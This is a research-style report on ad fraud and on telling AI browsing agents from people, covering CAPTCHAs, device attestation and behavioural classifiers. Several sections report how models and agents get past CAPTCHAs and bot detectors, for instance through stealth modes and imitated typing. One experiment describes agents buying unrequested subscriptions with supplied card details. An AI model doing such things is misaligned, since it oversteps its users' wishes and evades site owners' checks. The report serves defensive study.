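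Google's wording is also unclear about delegated agents. *How we’re using AI in new ways to fight invalid traffic*, a Google post (Bjorke, 2025), describes valid activity as coming from "a real person with genuine interest". A delegated agent can act on its user's genuine interest without being a real person. Google's help page also lists software that imitates human browsing as an example of invalid traffic, so a literal reading would exclude every agent, even one that has just made a purchase.

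A different approach is to count an ad only when a person sees it. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that publishers attach ads to their content in a form agents can read. The agent's chat window would then show the ads to the user, and the publisher would earn money when they appeared. The paper concedes that companies running agents have little reason to show other people's ads, especially if they sell their own.

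Some ads already take a similar route, through servers that connect AI agents to outside tools using a common protocol. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef and Montazer, 2026) examined 101,363 open server addresses and found ads in the results of 0.57% of them. The practice is rare, although 173 advertising networks already target agents. Only 9.3% of the ads carried an explicit sponsored label. The model determines whether the user sees the ad or its label, so delivering an ad to an agent does not prove that it reached a person.

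### What agents do with ads in controlled tests

Experiments can partly answer whether an agent's click reflects anyone's interest. Stöckl and Nitu (2025), in *Are AI Agents interacting with Online Ads?*, built a mock hotel-booking site with a banner for a romantic hotel in Paris and a sponsored listing among the ordinary results. They gave agents ten tasks, such as booking a cheap romantic holiday, and ran each task ten times per model. In a second version, they put the banner's text inside an image, where an agent reading only the page's code couldn't see it.

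| Model | Text banner: banner clicks | Text banner: sponsored clicks | Image banner: banner clicks | Image banner: sponsored clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 | 0 | 27 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 59 | 12 | 18 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29 | 3 | 47 | 4 |

OpenAI's Operator, which works from screenshots, clicked the text banner 47 times and the sponsored listing 20 times in its 100 runs.

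People click far fewer than one banner in a hundred, but these ads fitted the tasks unusually well because most of the tasks asked for a romantic trip. The agents also followed their instructions. When the task asked for a cheap holiday, they nearly always chose the cheapest hotel, whatever the banner offered. GPT-4o made 56 bookings after 59 clicks on the text banner, and Claude made 51 after 59. A hotel paying by the click would welcome such visitors, but the Council's current rules would exclude them if a firm identified them as bots.

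A follow-up experiment gives less reason to treat an agent's purchases as a sign of its user's interest. Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025), in *Machine-Readable Ads*, copied an Austrian newspaper's website and asked agents to find any competition and enter it, which required a purchase. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet bought a subscription in every trial and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 70%, using fake card details the experimenters had supplied. The newspaper would have recorded new subscribers, although the user had asked for a competition and shown no interest in the paper.

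Whether the agents clicked also depended on how the page was built. In 40 runs per model of subscription-related tasks, none of them clicked the side banners, which were linked images. When the experimenters laid a button over each banner, the agents began clicking the left one but never clicked the right one. A rise in clicks from agents might therefore mean only that an advertiser had changed the code. The agents also never scrolled beyond two screens.

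Stöckl and Nitu cite work by Zhang and colleagues in which agents clicked deceptive pop-ups 86% of the time. A publisher paid by the click could earn money from such clicks without running any bots, because the clicks would come from other people's agents. The Council already treats tricking users into clicking as sophisticated invalid traffic, but a measurement firm would have to notice the trick. Honest ad labels, by contrast, may discourage agents. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes research in which shopping agents penalised products labelled "Sponsored" and favoured those the platform endorsed.

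The two Austrian experiments show that agents will click ads, but they ran on mock sites with no live advertising network, so they can't show whether a network would bill for the clicks. They also used 2025 models, which are much weaker than current ones. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT Atlas browser could drain ad budgets by mimicking human clicks* reports a warning from the marketing software company Search Atlas that clicks from OpenAI's Atlas browser look just like a person's. The warning is plausible because the browser is built on the same base as Chrome. An advertiser would still need to compare known agent clicks with its invoice to find out how many it paid for.

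### Why estimates of ad fraud disagree

Published rates of invalid traffic range from under 1% to 40%. The highest comes from Anura, which sells fraud detection. Its global figure rose from 26% in January 2026 to 31% in February and 40% by June, according to eMarketer's *AI-powered ad fraud distorts campaign data as invalid traffic hits 40%*. The other figures below appear in PPC Land's overview. Lunio, which specialises in invalid clicks, supplied two of them.

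| Company | What it measured | Period | Invalid share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoubleVerify | Fraud and sophisticated invalid traffic in North America | Reported July 2026 | 0.6% |
| Integral Ad Science | Invalid traffic worldwide | Just before the 2026 World Cup | 1.2% |
| Lunio | Retail search campaigns without Google's AI Max | April to June 2026 | 3.1% |
| Lunio | LinkedIn advertising | January to March 2026 | 17.6% |
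| Anura | Invalid traffic worldwide | June 2026 | 40% |

The low estimates of invalid traffic come mostly from campaigns that already use the verification companies' protection. Low rates in those campaigns make the product look effective, while high rates in unprotected campaigns help companies win new customers. Rates also differ between impressions and clicks, because someone trying to drain a rival's search budget has to click on its ads, but someone faking traffic on a display site may only need to load pages. Some figures include harmless crawlers, and others try to count only fraud.

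Counts also differ in whether they come before or after the platforms' own filters. Suppose 40 of 100 clicks are invalid and the platform removes 36 of them before billing. The advertiser pays for 64 clicks, of which four, or about 6%, are invalid. If the platform removes only 20, the advertiser pays for 80 clicks, and a quarter are invalid. Anura's 40% could therefore be compatible with either modest or large losses.

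Anura's estimate of losses to ad fraud seems to make little allowance for filtering. It puts them at $165 billion for 2025, about 22% of the just over $750 billion that advertisers spent. That share is not far below the 25% to 28% of traffic Anura judged fraudulent that year. Other estimates also vary widely. Adalytics quotes a World Federation of Advertisers forecast of more than $50 billion in annual fraud by 2025, and a Juniper Research forecast of $100 billion by 2023. In 2014, the detection company White Ops, now called HUMAN, and the Association of National Advertisers ran one of the first large studies, covering 181 campaigns by 36 companies. They extrapolated from those campaigns to worldwide bot losses of $6.3 billion for 2015.

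Detection errors can also inflate an estimate. For any detector,

share flagged = true share × share caught + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

If 2% of traffic is invalid and a detector catches 80% of it but wrongly flags 10% of real people, it flags 11.4% of all visitors, which overstates invalid traffic. University of Bamberg researchers measured a range of false-positive rates that includes 10%. Missed fraud lowers the estimate.

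Anura attributes its 2026 increase to fraudsters using AI to imitate human browsing. AI browsing agents can't have directly produced much of the increase if Packer is even roughly right that they made up 0.2% of visitors in November. Fraudsters may have used AI to write better scripts, but a new mix of customers or a more sensitive detector could also have raised the figure. DoubleVerify's rates in the same period fell 41% from a year earlier in North America and 45% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. There may have been less fraud, or DoubleVerify may no longer detect some of it.

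Reported rates can also jump for purely technical reasons. In July 2025 Google changed three measures in its buying platform, which was likely to roughly double the invalid impressions it reported. Bjorke reports that invalid traffic from deceptive or disruptive ad placements fell 40% after Google began using language models to review sites and apps, but this doesn't show whether Google has become better at recognising agents.

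A sound estimate would start with a random sample of advertising spending, weighted by the money involved and including campaigns without protection. Researchers could add visits from known bots, current AI agents and consenting people to that traffic to measure how often each detector missed a bot or flagged a person. They could then correct the total with the formula above. They would have to trace every click to the invoice and any later credit, and report unknown visitors and delegated agents separately. To measure a trend, they would also have to run the same detector on old and new traffic.

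No single company can do all this. Advertisers have the invoices but don't know how the platform classified each click, while measurement firms classify impressions without seeing the bills. Google has both the bills and the classifications for the ads it sells, but keeps the classifications secret. A smaller test is possible if a network agrees to it. An auditor could send a few thousand labelled agent visits through live campaigns, check how many appear on the final bill, and then refund the advertisers.

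## CAPTCHAs and device checks

Advertising filters judge visitors by the traces they leave, but a website can also stop visitors and test them, usually with a CAPTCHA ("Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart"). The site sets a task that is easy for people and hard for software, and treats anyone who completes it as a person. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes the premise as economic. The task had to take people little effort but make it too expensive to open accounts or scrape pages at machine speed.

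A CAPTCHA task must also be short, need no special knowledge and have an answer that a computer can check. The tasks that qualify mostly test perception and simple reasoning, so designers have few left once models match people at both.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the first CAPTCHAs, which asked people to type distorted letters, according to *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2019) from W3C, the web's main standards body. Neural networks learned to read the letters, so sites switched to grids of photographs. When vision models learned to label the photographs, companies such as Arkose Labs introduced small logic games. In May 2025, *Open CaptchaWorld* tested agents on 20 types of newer puzzle. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles, far more than any model did. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that by early 2026, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro solved every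 puzzle that asked them to pick out an animal, and 80% to 90% of "Bingo" puzzles, in which the solver swaps two squares to complete a line.

### How often models and people succeed

Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, tested eight models on ten types of CAPTCHA in a simulated browser. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, solving 90% on uncluttered pages. Four of the models read distorted text perfectly, but none scored above 56% at clicking icons in a set order. On harder versions of five of the types, Opus's average fell to 62%.

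Song and colleagues then accepted a correct answer only if the clicks and drags behind it also passed a set of rules. On the eight CAPTCHA types they tested this way, Opus's success rate fell from 88% to 24%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best average, 45%. Although they wrote the rules themselves and did not try to reproduce a commercial detector, the drop is a reason to check how a visitor moves as well as the answer. The check is a weak barrier if a site allows retries, because an agent with a 45% success rate would pass at least once in three independent attempts 83% of the time.

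Some researchers have responded with new puzzles. Liu and colleagues built 27 types, including some whose answers appear only through movement or interaction and never in a single screenshot. *When Being Wrong Is Right* (Bao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) introduces new audio CAPTCHAs, the usual alternative for blind people, and compares them with nine earlier ones. The table gives the highest rate that any model achieved.

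| CAPTCHA | People's success rate | Best model's success rate | Typical time for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-Gen, 27 new visual types | 98.8% | 5.9% | 31 seconds |
| Nine earlier audio types | 6% to 96% | 45% to 100% | 16 to 42 seconds |
| New audio, labelling sounds | 78% | 19% | 51 seconds |
| New audio, counting sounds | 90% | 17% | 29 seconds |
| Both new audio tasks together | 76% | 3% | 82 seconds |

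On five of the nine earlier types of audio CAPTCHA, people succeeded less than 40% of the time and the best model succeeded at least 45%, so those tests were easier for software than for people.

The new audio tasks reward a mistake that people reliably make. A clip might contain ten sounds, four of them too low or too faint for most people to hear. Software that analyses the recording finds ten, but the accepted answer is six. Analysing the recording better therefore doesn't help a model, but predicting more accurately what people hear would. Bao and colleagues didn't test models trained to do this. Their 50 participants were adult native English speakers recruited online, so the results are weak evidence of how blind users would do. Someone with hearing loss might count five sounds and fail.

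The Next-Gen result also depends on how Liu and colleagues chose the puzzles. They kept a type only if Gemini 3 Flash solved fewer than 30% of a trial set and people solved more than 90%, which guaranteed a gap between people and the models of the time. Newer models have probably narrowed that gap. People without a computing background solved 85.2%, well below the headline figure.

### What a solved puzzle costs

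Even a CAPTCHA that no model can solve must be solvable by people, and some will solve it for money. *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026), which proposes a check based on heat images, puts the price at $1 to $4 per thousand CAPTCHAs. *How Secure is Your Website?* (2023) examined five solving services, four of which advertised that humans did all the work. The fifth advertised that AI did.

Fakers can hire people to solve CAPTCHAs, so no CAPTCHA needs to cost them more than human solvers charge. Gemini 3 Flash's run on the Next-Gen puzzles cost $6.50, but it solved so few that each success cost about 39 cents. GPT-5.2's run cost $3,122, or more than $100 per success. A person who takes 31 seconds per puzzle and earns $2 an hour would cost 1.7 cents per puzzle. Making puzzles harder for AI can't raise the cost above that unless the puzzles also take people longer to solve.

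Sites mostly use CAPTCHAs when someone registers or logs in, because few people would solve one before every song or page. One solved CAPTCHA can therefore cover thousands of engagement signals. At 0.4 cents per solution, Michael Smith could have bought one for each of his 1,040 streaming accounts for about $4. If the services had required a new solution from each account every day, he would have paid about $125 of the $99,216 he expected to earn each month.

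### What challenges cost everyone else

Cloudflare once estimated that CAPTCHAs waste 500 human years every day, according to Packet Storm's *Apple's iOS 16 will give you an alternative to irritating CAPTCHA tests*. At half a minute each, that is roughly half a billion puzzles a day.

Suppose a site showed a Next-Gen puzzle to 30,000 visitors, of whom 100 were agents, which is Packer's ratio. The people would spend about 257 hours on it in total. The puzzle would stop 94 of the agents, but about 360 people would also fail their first attempt, or about 4,400 if they did only as well as the people without a computing background. Existing CAPTCHAs may be harder for people. *IllusionCAPTCHA* (2025) found in a study of 23 people that most failed their first attempt within a one-minute limit, and some needed more than three attempts.

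Sites reduce the burden by challenging only visitors who look suspicious, but Fastly's *Private Access Tokens* notes that people with privacy-protecting browser settings tend to get more CAPTCHAs than typical users. Blind people need an audio version, because screen readers rely on text descriptions of images and a description of a CAPTCHA would also give software the answer. People who are both deaf and blind can't use the audio version either.

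These alternatives also weaken the main test. McNeal (2026) reports in *Google wants you to prove you're human* that in July 2026 Google was testing a check that analyses webcam video of a person's hand making gestures. Anyone who can't do it gets a visual or audio puzzle instead. A faker can choose the puzzle too, so the check is no harder to pass than the easiest puzzle.

### Charging visitors computing time

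A proof-of-work challenge makes the visitor's computer solve a puzzle, so the visitor doesn't have to see, hear or click anything. The site sends the browser a random string. The browser combines the string with one number after another and puts each combination through a scrambling function called a hash, until the result starts with a set number of zeros in binary. For *k* zeros this takes about 2^k attempts on average, while the site can check the answer with one.

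The right difficulty is hard to set, however. Suppose a browser tries a million numbers a second, so a puzzle with 20 zeros takes about one second. If a rented processor core costs 4 cents an hour, that second costs a faker about a thousandth of a cent. To cancel out the 0.1 cents that a publisher earns from a display view, the puzzle would have to take 90 seconds, or seven and a half minutes on a phone that is five times slower. A faker with specialised hardware could pay far less to solve the same puzzle.

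Proof of work can still block simple crawlers, which never attempt the puzzle. But an AI agent's browser solves it automatically, at a trivial cost compared with the model calls.

### How a device maker vouches for a visitor

Device attestation replaces the puzzle with a statement from the company that made the phone or computer. Apple's version, Private Access Tokens, works on iPhones and Macs and uses an open protocol called Privacy Pass:

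1. The browser requests a page. The site rejects the request with a message asking for a token.
2. The device creates a random number for the token, disguises it mathematically and proves to Apple, using keys stored in its hardware, that it is genuine.
3. Apple checks the proof and passes the disguised number to a separate company, the issuer, without saying whose device it came from.
4. The issuer signs the disguised number and sends it back.
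5. The device removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number, and repeats its request with the token attached. The site checks the signature against the issuer's public key.

The disguise uses an RSA blind signature. The issuer publishes two numbers, *n* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. It chooses them so that raising a number to the power *e*, then to the power *d*, and taking the remainder after dividing by *n* gives the original number back. To get a signature on *m*, the device picks a random *r* and sends *m* × *r*^e. The issuer raises this to the power *d*, which gives *m*^d × *r*, and the device divides by *r* to get the signature *m*^d.

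Real keys are hundreds of digits long, but this example uses *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7. A device that wants a signature on 5 picks *r* = 2, computes 5 × 2³ = 40, and sends the remainder after division by 33, which is 7. The issuer computes 7⁷, which leaves 28, and the device divides that by *r* to get 14. The site checks that 14³ leaves 5. The issuer saw only 7 and 28, so it can't connect the token 5 with the device that asked for it.

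As Apple explained in a talk, a site can therefore check that a token is valid but can't use it to identify a device or recognise it later. The site still receives the network address and whatever else the browser normally reveals. According to Cloudflare's *Private Access Tokens*, the check also covers the application making the request, so a valid token shows that the visitor is using signed software on an authentic device.

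Fastly says the process needs no human interaction. Tokens are therefore much less annoying than CAPTCHAs, and a site could request them far more often, but a token can't show that a person is present.

### Real phones without real users

A token proves that somebody has a genuine device, and devices cost money. If a phone farm buys used phones for $60 each and they last a year, each phone costs $5 a month. The fake family-plan listener described earlier made $1.53 a month before device and agent costs. One account per phone would lose money, but four would cover the phone's cost. If the phones instead produced $1 advertising clicks, five counted clicks a month would cover it.

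The number of accounts sharing a phone is therefore important, but the token's privacy protections prevent a streaming service from counting them. The device maker could limit how many tokens it approves per device, but a limit strict enough to restrict phone farms would also affect people who browse a lot.

If an agent controls a supported browser on its owner's Mac, the token is just as valid as when the owner is clicking. That may be the right outcome for a shopper's agent, but a site can't treat the resulting page views as human attention. Zhen and Hamilton (2025), in *Enabling a safe agentic web with reCAPTCHA*, acknowledge that agents can use their owner's existing session. An agent on a cloud computer, such as Muse, doesn't have its owner's device, so a check that requires the device would stop it even if its owner wants to buy something.

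Google's newer check, reCAPTCHA Mobile Verification, asks the visitor to scan a QR code with a phone. Zhen and Hamilton say this provides assurance that a unique human is present, because software can't cheaply fake a person using a unique piece of hardware. The scan makes simple scripts much less useful, but one click-farm worker with a rack of phones can scan codes for many accounts. The owner of a cloud agent can also scan a code and then let the agent browse.

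### Who relies on device checks, and who controls them

Google and Cloudflare are the most important users of Apple's tokens. According to Google Cloud's *Understand how Fraud Defense uses Private Access Tokens*, Google uses them as one of several signals in Fraud Defense, the service that now includes reCAPTCHA, and doesn't penalise devices that can't produce them. Zhen (2026), in *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA*, says Google's fraud data protects more than 14 million domains, though not all of them necessarily use device checks. Cloudflare requests the tokens automatically for its customers. InfoQ (2026) notes that Cloudflare also offers its own challenge, Turnstile, and that Amazon's cloud division sells CAPTCHAs. Google's QR check is still an experimental preview.

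The main objection is that device makers gain control over who can use the web. In 2023 Google proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have let websites require a signed description of a visitor's device and software. Google dropped the plan after public protest. Educated Guesswork's *The endpoint of Web Environment Integrity is a closed Web* argued that such checks would lead to a closed web. Doctorow (2026) makes the same case against the QR check in *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible*, written for the digital-rights group EFF. He warns that sites able to inspect a device could refuse people who block advertisements or use add-ons to make pages readable.

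The QR check already excludes some phones. Android Authority's *Google's next-gen reCAPTCHA system could spell trouble for de-Googled phones* (2026) reports that on Android the check needs a recent version of Google Play Services, so phones running versions of Android without Google's software fail by default. Kushnir (2026), who works for a rival CAPTCHA company, argues that each successful check also reveals to Google which certified device visited which site and when. He infers this from the design and doesn't show that Google keeps such a record. Apple's blind signatures directly address this privacy risk, but they don't change who decides which devices are genuine.

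People without an approved phone can still get through for now, because Google offers visual and audio challenges as alternatives, according to its support page. But an agent that can solve those challenges doesn't need a phone either. Removing them would shut out anyone without an approved device, which would make Doctorow's objection much stronger.

Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Shopify are working on a way around this, called Private Access Control Tokens. Sites that already have good evidence that a visitor is a person would issue anonymous tokens, which that person or an agent acting for them could use on other sites. The proposal says the system shouldn't exclude particular devices or browsers. But TechSpot's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Edge, and Firefox to tackle bot traffic* (2026) notes that it isn't yet clear what evidence would be good enough, and that the criteria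 could still make some browsers less likely to receive a token.

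## Detecting agents by how they move, type and scroll

A visitor can pass a CAPTCHA or device check and then hand the browser to an agent. To detect this, a website can measure how the visitor moves the pointer, types, scrolls and pauses throughout the visit, and compare the results with those of known people and known agents. Security researchers call this behavioural biometrics.

### What a page can record

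Browsers pass information about a visitor's actions to the page's JavaScript so that menus can open and buttons can respond. Each time the pointer moves, the browser creates a record called an event, which gives the pointer's position and the time. Pressing a key, releasing it and scrolling each create events too. A short script can log all these events to the millisecond and send the log to the website, and the browser doesn't ask the visitor for permission.

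Most classifiers need a fixed list of numbers, called features, so the site has to summarise the log. Someone who moves the pointer to a button 500 pixels away might produce 40 events along a curved path 560 pixels long. Dividing 500 by 560 gives a feature called path efficiency, here 0.89. If the person then presses one key at 0 milliseconds, releases it at 95, and presses the next at 210, the first key's hold time is 95 milliseconds and the gap between the keys is 115. The features are usually averages and spreads of such measurements over the visit. If a visitor never types, researchers often enter −1 for hold time to distinguish a missing value from a very small one.

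The site then trains a classifier on visits whose origin it already knows. Most of the 2026 experiments used decision trees, which sort visits using a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as whether the average gap between keys is under 20 milliseconds. The training software picks the questions that best separate the known examples. A single tree makes many mistakes, so a random forest combines the predictions of many trees, while programs such as XGBoost add small trees one by one, each correcting the earlier ones' errors.

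The same classifier can also use a browser fingerprint, the set of technical properties that a browser and device reveal, such as screen size, time zone, installed fonts and the number of processor cores. The server receives other traits before the page loads, including the network address and the list of encryption methods the browser offers. Behavioural features take longer to collect than a fingerprint, which is available at once, but they describe what is operating the machine rather than the machine itself.

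Many sites already collect some of this data. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) cites an earlier count in which 32% of the crawler-blocking sites among the 10,000 most popular used browser fingerprints. It is harder to count the sites that collect movement data, because the data often goes to an outside service. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's reCAPTCHA analyses pointer movements, cookies and device history. Google's fraud service is so widely used that a very large number of sites probably send Google movement data that their owners never look at.

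### Seven agents and 56 students

Wang and colleagues built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping, and replying to a forum thread. They ran seven agents for 1,000 trials each. Five were commercial products: Claude for Chrome, Comet, Meta's Manus, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Atlas browser. The other two, Browser Use and Skyvern, are open source. For comparison, 56 undergraduates did each task three times on their own computers. That should have produced 504 human sessions, although the paper reports 546.

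None of the agents moved the pointer continuously. The pointer jumped to each target just before the click, whereas the students' pointers left a trail of events. The agents' typing also looked mechanical. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted whole passages. Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern pressed individual keys but averaged 1.4 to 9.5 milliseconds between them, far faster than anyone can type. Claude normally filled a field in one step. When instructed to type, it held each key for less than a millisecond.

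Some plausible signs of an agent turned out to be weak. Manus and Skyvern pressed the delete key about as often as the students did, Manus because it cleared fields before filling them and Skyvern because it typed several versions of the same answer. On average, ChatGPT Agent scrolled farther and for longer than the students did.

Wang and colleagues extracted 418 fingerprint features and 50 behavioural features from each session. They trained an XGBoost classifier on 80% of the sessions and tested whether it could tell which of the seven agents, or a human, had produced each remaining session. They also trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a classifier's labels that are right with the share of cases it finds. A perfect score is 1.

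| Features | All tasks in training | Forum task new | Flight task new | Shopping task new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser fingerprint | 0.82 | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Classifying visitors by behaviour was nearly perfect on familiar tasks but much less accurate on new ones, so a site would need examples from its own pages. Some of the drop may come from confusing one agent with another, which matters less to a site that only wants to separate agents from people. Adding the fingerprint recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the test made fingerprints unusually informative. The students used their own computers, while the agents ran on the researchers' machines or their makers' cloud servers, so no student shared a fingerprint with an agent. In ordinary use, Claude for Chrome runs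 in its owner's browser and has the same fingerprint as its owner.

The perfect score is also less informative than it looks, because the test set held only about 109 human sessions. A detector that wrongly flagged 2.7% of human sessions would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of them. Many students probably also had sessions in both the training and test sets, which makes the test easier than one on people the detector has never seen.

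Cloudflare's free bot controls blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus. Manus appears in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so the controls probably recognised the name it gave. Wang and colleagues' classifier, FP-Agent, detected all seven, but they had trained it on the same agents and website. The comparison shows that a free service aimed largely at crawlers misses agents that don't identify themselves, but not how well Cloudflare's paid products would detect them.

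The combined classifier reached its best accuracy after about one minute of activity, and the behavioural classifier after about three. Many engagement signals take less time. A display ad view counts soon after the ad appears, and a fake reader can click an ad and leave within ten seconds. Advertising code also often runs in its own frame on the page, where it receives only the pointer movements over the ad. A fake listener reveals even less, because playing an album takes one click. Behavioural detection therefore suits shops and forums better than display ads and song plays, which pay fakers automatically.

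### Traces of the software and of the model

Most detectors in use were built to tell people from ordinary bots. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four classifiers of this kind on 5,000 examples of human and simulated bot activity, then tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled Chrome through Playwright, a browser automation tool.

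| Classifier | Share of agent sessions passed as human |
|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 39.1% |
| SAINT, a neural network for tables of data | 34.5% |
| Random forest | 30.0% |
| XGBoost | 0% |

When Choudhary and colleagues added "agent" as a third label and trained on agent sessions too, all three types of classifier caught every agent in each of ten runs. They blame the earlier failures on having only two labels, but the lack of agents in the training data is a simpler explanation. They concede that a two-label classifier would catch agents if its training data included agents labeled as bots. The main benefit of a third label is letting a site treat agents differently from fraudulent scripts, for instance by allowing an agent to buy something while leaving its page views out of the statistics.

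Choudhary and colleagues expected agents to be detectable by their rhythm, with a pause while the model runs and then a burst of actions. They designed four features to capture this, but removing all four did not change how many agents the classifier caught. It needed only two other features, how often the page received pointer-movement events and how much the length of clicks varied. The classifier had learned to recognise the automation software, Playwright, which produces few such events and makes clicks that all last about the same time.

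The classifiers were hard to fool by changing only the pointer's path, because the software left other traces. Choudhary and colleagues tried four levels of disguise in 1,274 further sessions, and the classifiers caught them all. Agents that control the browser without this kind of software may not leave such traces, and the researchers expect that some would escape. The human sessions came from people solving CAPTCHAs, who neither typed nor scrolled, which could have made them easier to tell apart from the agents. The researchers addressed this reasonably well by removing every feature that depended on the task, and the classifiers still caught every agent.

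Their search for the smallest useful set of features also found a detector that caught 100% of agents using only the straightness of the pointer's path, but it did so by labelling every visitor an agent, including all the people. A company could make this detector look perfect by advertising only the share of agents it caught.

AgentShield, by Ali, Karim and colleagues (2026), uses web forms to draw out behaviour that helps distinguish agents from people. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?*, by Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026), describes how one of these forms reveals new fields as the visitor completes earlier ones, so the site can measure the visitor's reaction time. The detectors also use pointer movements and how long each key is held. They flagged all 139 sessions by ordinary agents and none of the 11 human ones. On the simpler form, agents averaged about 21 pointer movements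 and people about 110, but all 11 human sessions came from six of AgentShield's own authors.

An agent's behavior can also reveal which model runs it. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models do research on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon using identical browsing software, then tried to identify each model from its clicks, scrolls and timing. F1 scores for individual models ranged from 45% to 96%, compared with about 7% for guessing. The intervals between actions were the most useful features. Choudhary and colleagues used only one model, so their experiment couldn't reveal differences between models. *Known By Their Actions* also found that a classifier trained with one piece of browsing software did little better than chance when the same models used another. These results suggest that a detector may need new examples whenever an agent's maker changes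 the model or the software around it.

### Agents that pass the defences and still stand out

Fayolle and colleagues compared what websites block with what they could detect. They set up nine websites protected by one or more common defences, including CAPTCHAs, proof of work and Cloudflare's free tools, and one without protection. They visited the sites with six agents, several older automation tools and ordinary browsers. OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome got through every defence when they used Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 model. These results may slightly overstate the agents' success, because the locally run tools used university network addresses with good reputations. Cloudflare's bot-fighting tool even let through simple scrapers that identified themselves.

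A random forest could nevertheless tell agents, automation tools and human visits apart using only technical traits. Its accuracy was 60% with network addresses alone, 45% with details of the encrypted connection, 93% with browser fingerprints and 99.3% with all three. Agents running in the cloud were the easiest to identify because their machines are uniform. ChatGPT Agent, for example, always reported 13 processor cores and the same unusual screen size.

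Some agent programs offer "stealth" modes to avoid detection, but these often made them easier to detect. Browser Use's cloud version normally passed Google's reCAPTCHA and Cloudflare's bot-fighting tool but failed both in stealth mode, where its traffic came from IP addresses that already had a bad reputation. Crawl4AI, a crawling program that uses language models, failed two checks in stealth mode that it had otherwise passed, and passed one that it had otherwise failed. Its altered settings contradicted one another, which is rare in real browsers.

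The human baseline was thin here too, because every human visit came from two of the researchers' own Linux computers, running Chrome or Firefox. The classifier therefore only had to recognise two machines. A site with a million visitors would see thousands of unusual combinations of fonts, screens and settings from real people.

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, combined network traits with behaviour. A decision tree using just four features identified six agents, people and traditional crawlers with 100% accuracy. Claude and Gemini looked almost identical at the network level but used the mouse and keyboard differently. Kang and colleagues also designed pages to expose how an agent reads. One page hides a button until the pointer passes over a panel, and another has quiz answers whose hidden labels don't match the visible text. An agent that works from the page's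 code could click the hidden button without moving the pointer over the panel. Their classifier was much weaker early in a visit, with an F1 score just above 60% after three requests.

None of the five studies tested Meta's Muse, the largest source of agent traffic in HUMAN's October count. Muse runs in the cloud, so its behavior may well be as uniform as ChatGPT Agent's. Most of the studies also tested models that newer ones have replaced.

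### Unfamiliar devices and newer imitations

Nilforushan and colleagues built an agent to evade detection, and it escaped the research detectors they ran on it. Their results on why those detectors had earlier scored so high are more useful to defenders.

They first reanalysed FP-Agent's data, using only browser traits and the headers that accompany each request. A simple classifier reached a ROC-AUC of 0.980, which is nearly perfect. But the seven agents had run on only seven devices in total, and when the researchers tested the classifier on devices absent from its training data, the score fell to 0.618. It had mostly learned to recognise particular machines rather than agents. The test didn't use movement or typing data, so it doesn't show how well those signals would carry over to new devices.

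Checks for contradictions between what a browser reports in different places held up better, at 0.774. One such check is whether the operating system named in the request headers matches the one JavaScript reports. These checks need no training and flagged none of the 546 human sessions. They flagged 1,954 of the 1,983 sessions by ChatGPT Agent and Manus, which run in the cloud, but only one of the 5,190 sessions by the other five agents. A site can therefore detect some cloud agents easily and with little risk of flagging people, but an agent in its owner's browser usually produces no such contradictions.

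Nilforushan and colleagues tested detectors of imitation typing and pointer movement. Detectors trained on examples from older imitation tools separated those tools from people almost perfectly, with scores above 0.99. On the newest imitations, the same kind of detector scored 0.500 for typing and 0.494 for the pointer, no better than chance. Training on the newest imitations raised the scores to 0.68 and 0.72, but a defender would need examples of them to do this. Even then, a site would have to flag many people to catch most of the fakes. A high score against older tools is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch newer ones.

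The timing between actions remained a clue, though a weak one so far. When AgentShield's form revealed a new field, people took 4.72 seconds on average to react, with a range of 2.15 to 9.02. The purpose-built agent was faster on average and more regular, taking 3.74 seconds with a range of 3.28 to 4.17. But the comparison covers only a few sessions, and a classifier that used only pacing scored 0.594, which wasn't distinguishable from chance with 11 human sessions.

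Some difference in timing may last, because an agent captures the page, waits for the model and then acts on what it saw, while a person keeps looking. Nilforushan and colleagues suggest that a site could make small changes to the page during an action and check whether the visitor reacts. They add that slow connections and assistive tools could delay a person's reaction too. Faster models would shorten the wait that the test depends on.

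### How many flagged visitors would be people

Nilforushan and colleagues also combined three methods: contradiction checks, a behavioural classifier, and a model that flagged traits missing from a reference sample of people. Counting a session as automated if at least one method flagged it caught 150 of 172 automated sessions (87%), but also flagged 2.58% of human sessions. The table applies these rates, which come from their test and not from a commercial detector, to a million visits, starting with Packer's estimate that agents make up 0.2% of visitors.

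| Agents' share of visits | Agents flagged | People flagged | Share of flagged visits that are people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1,740 | 25,748 | 94% |
| 2% | 17,400 | 25,284 | 59% |
| 20% | 174,000 | 20,640 | 11% |

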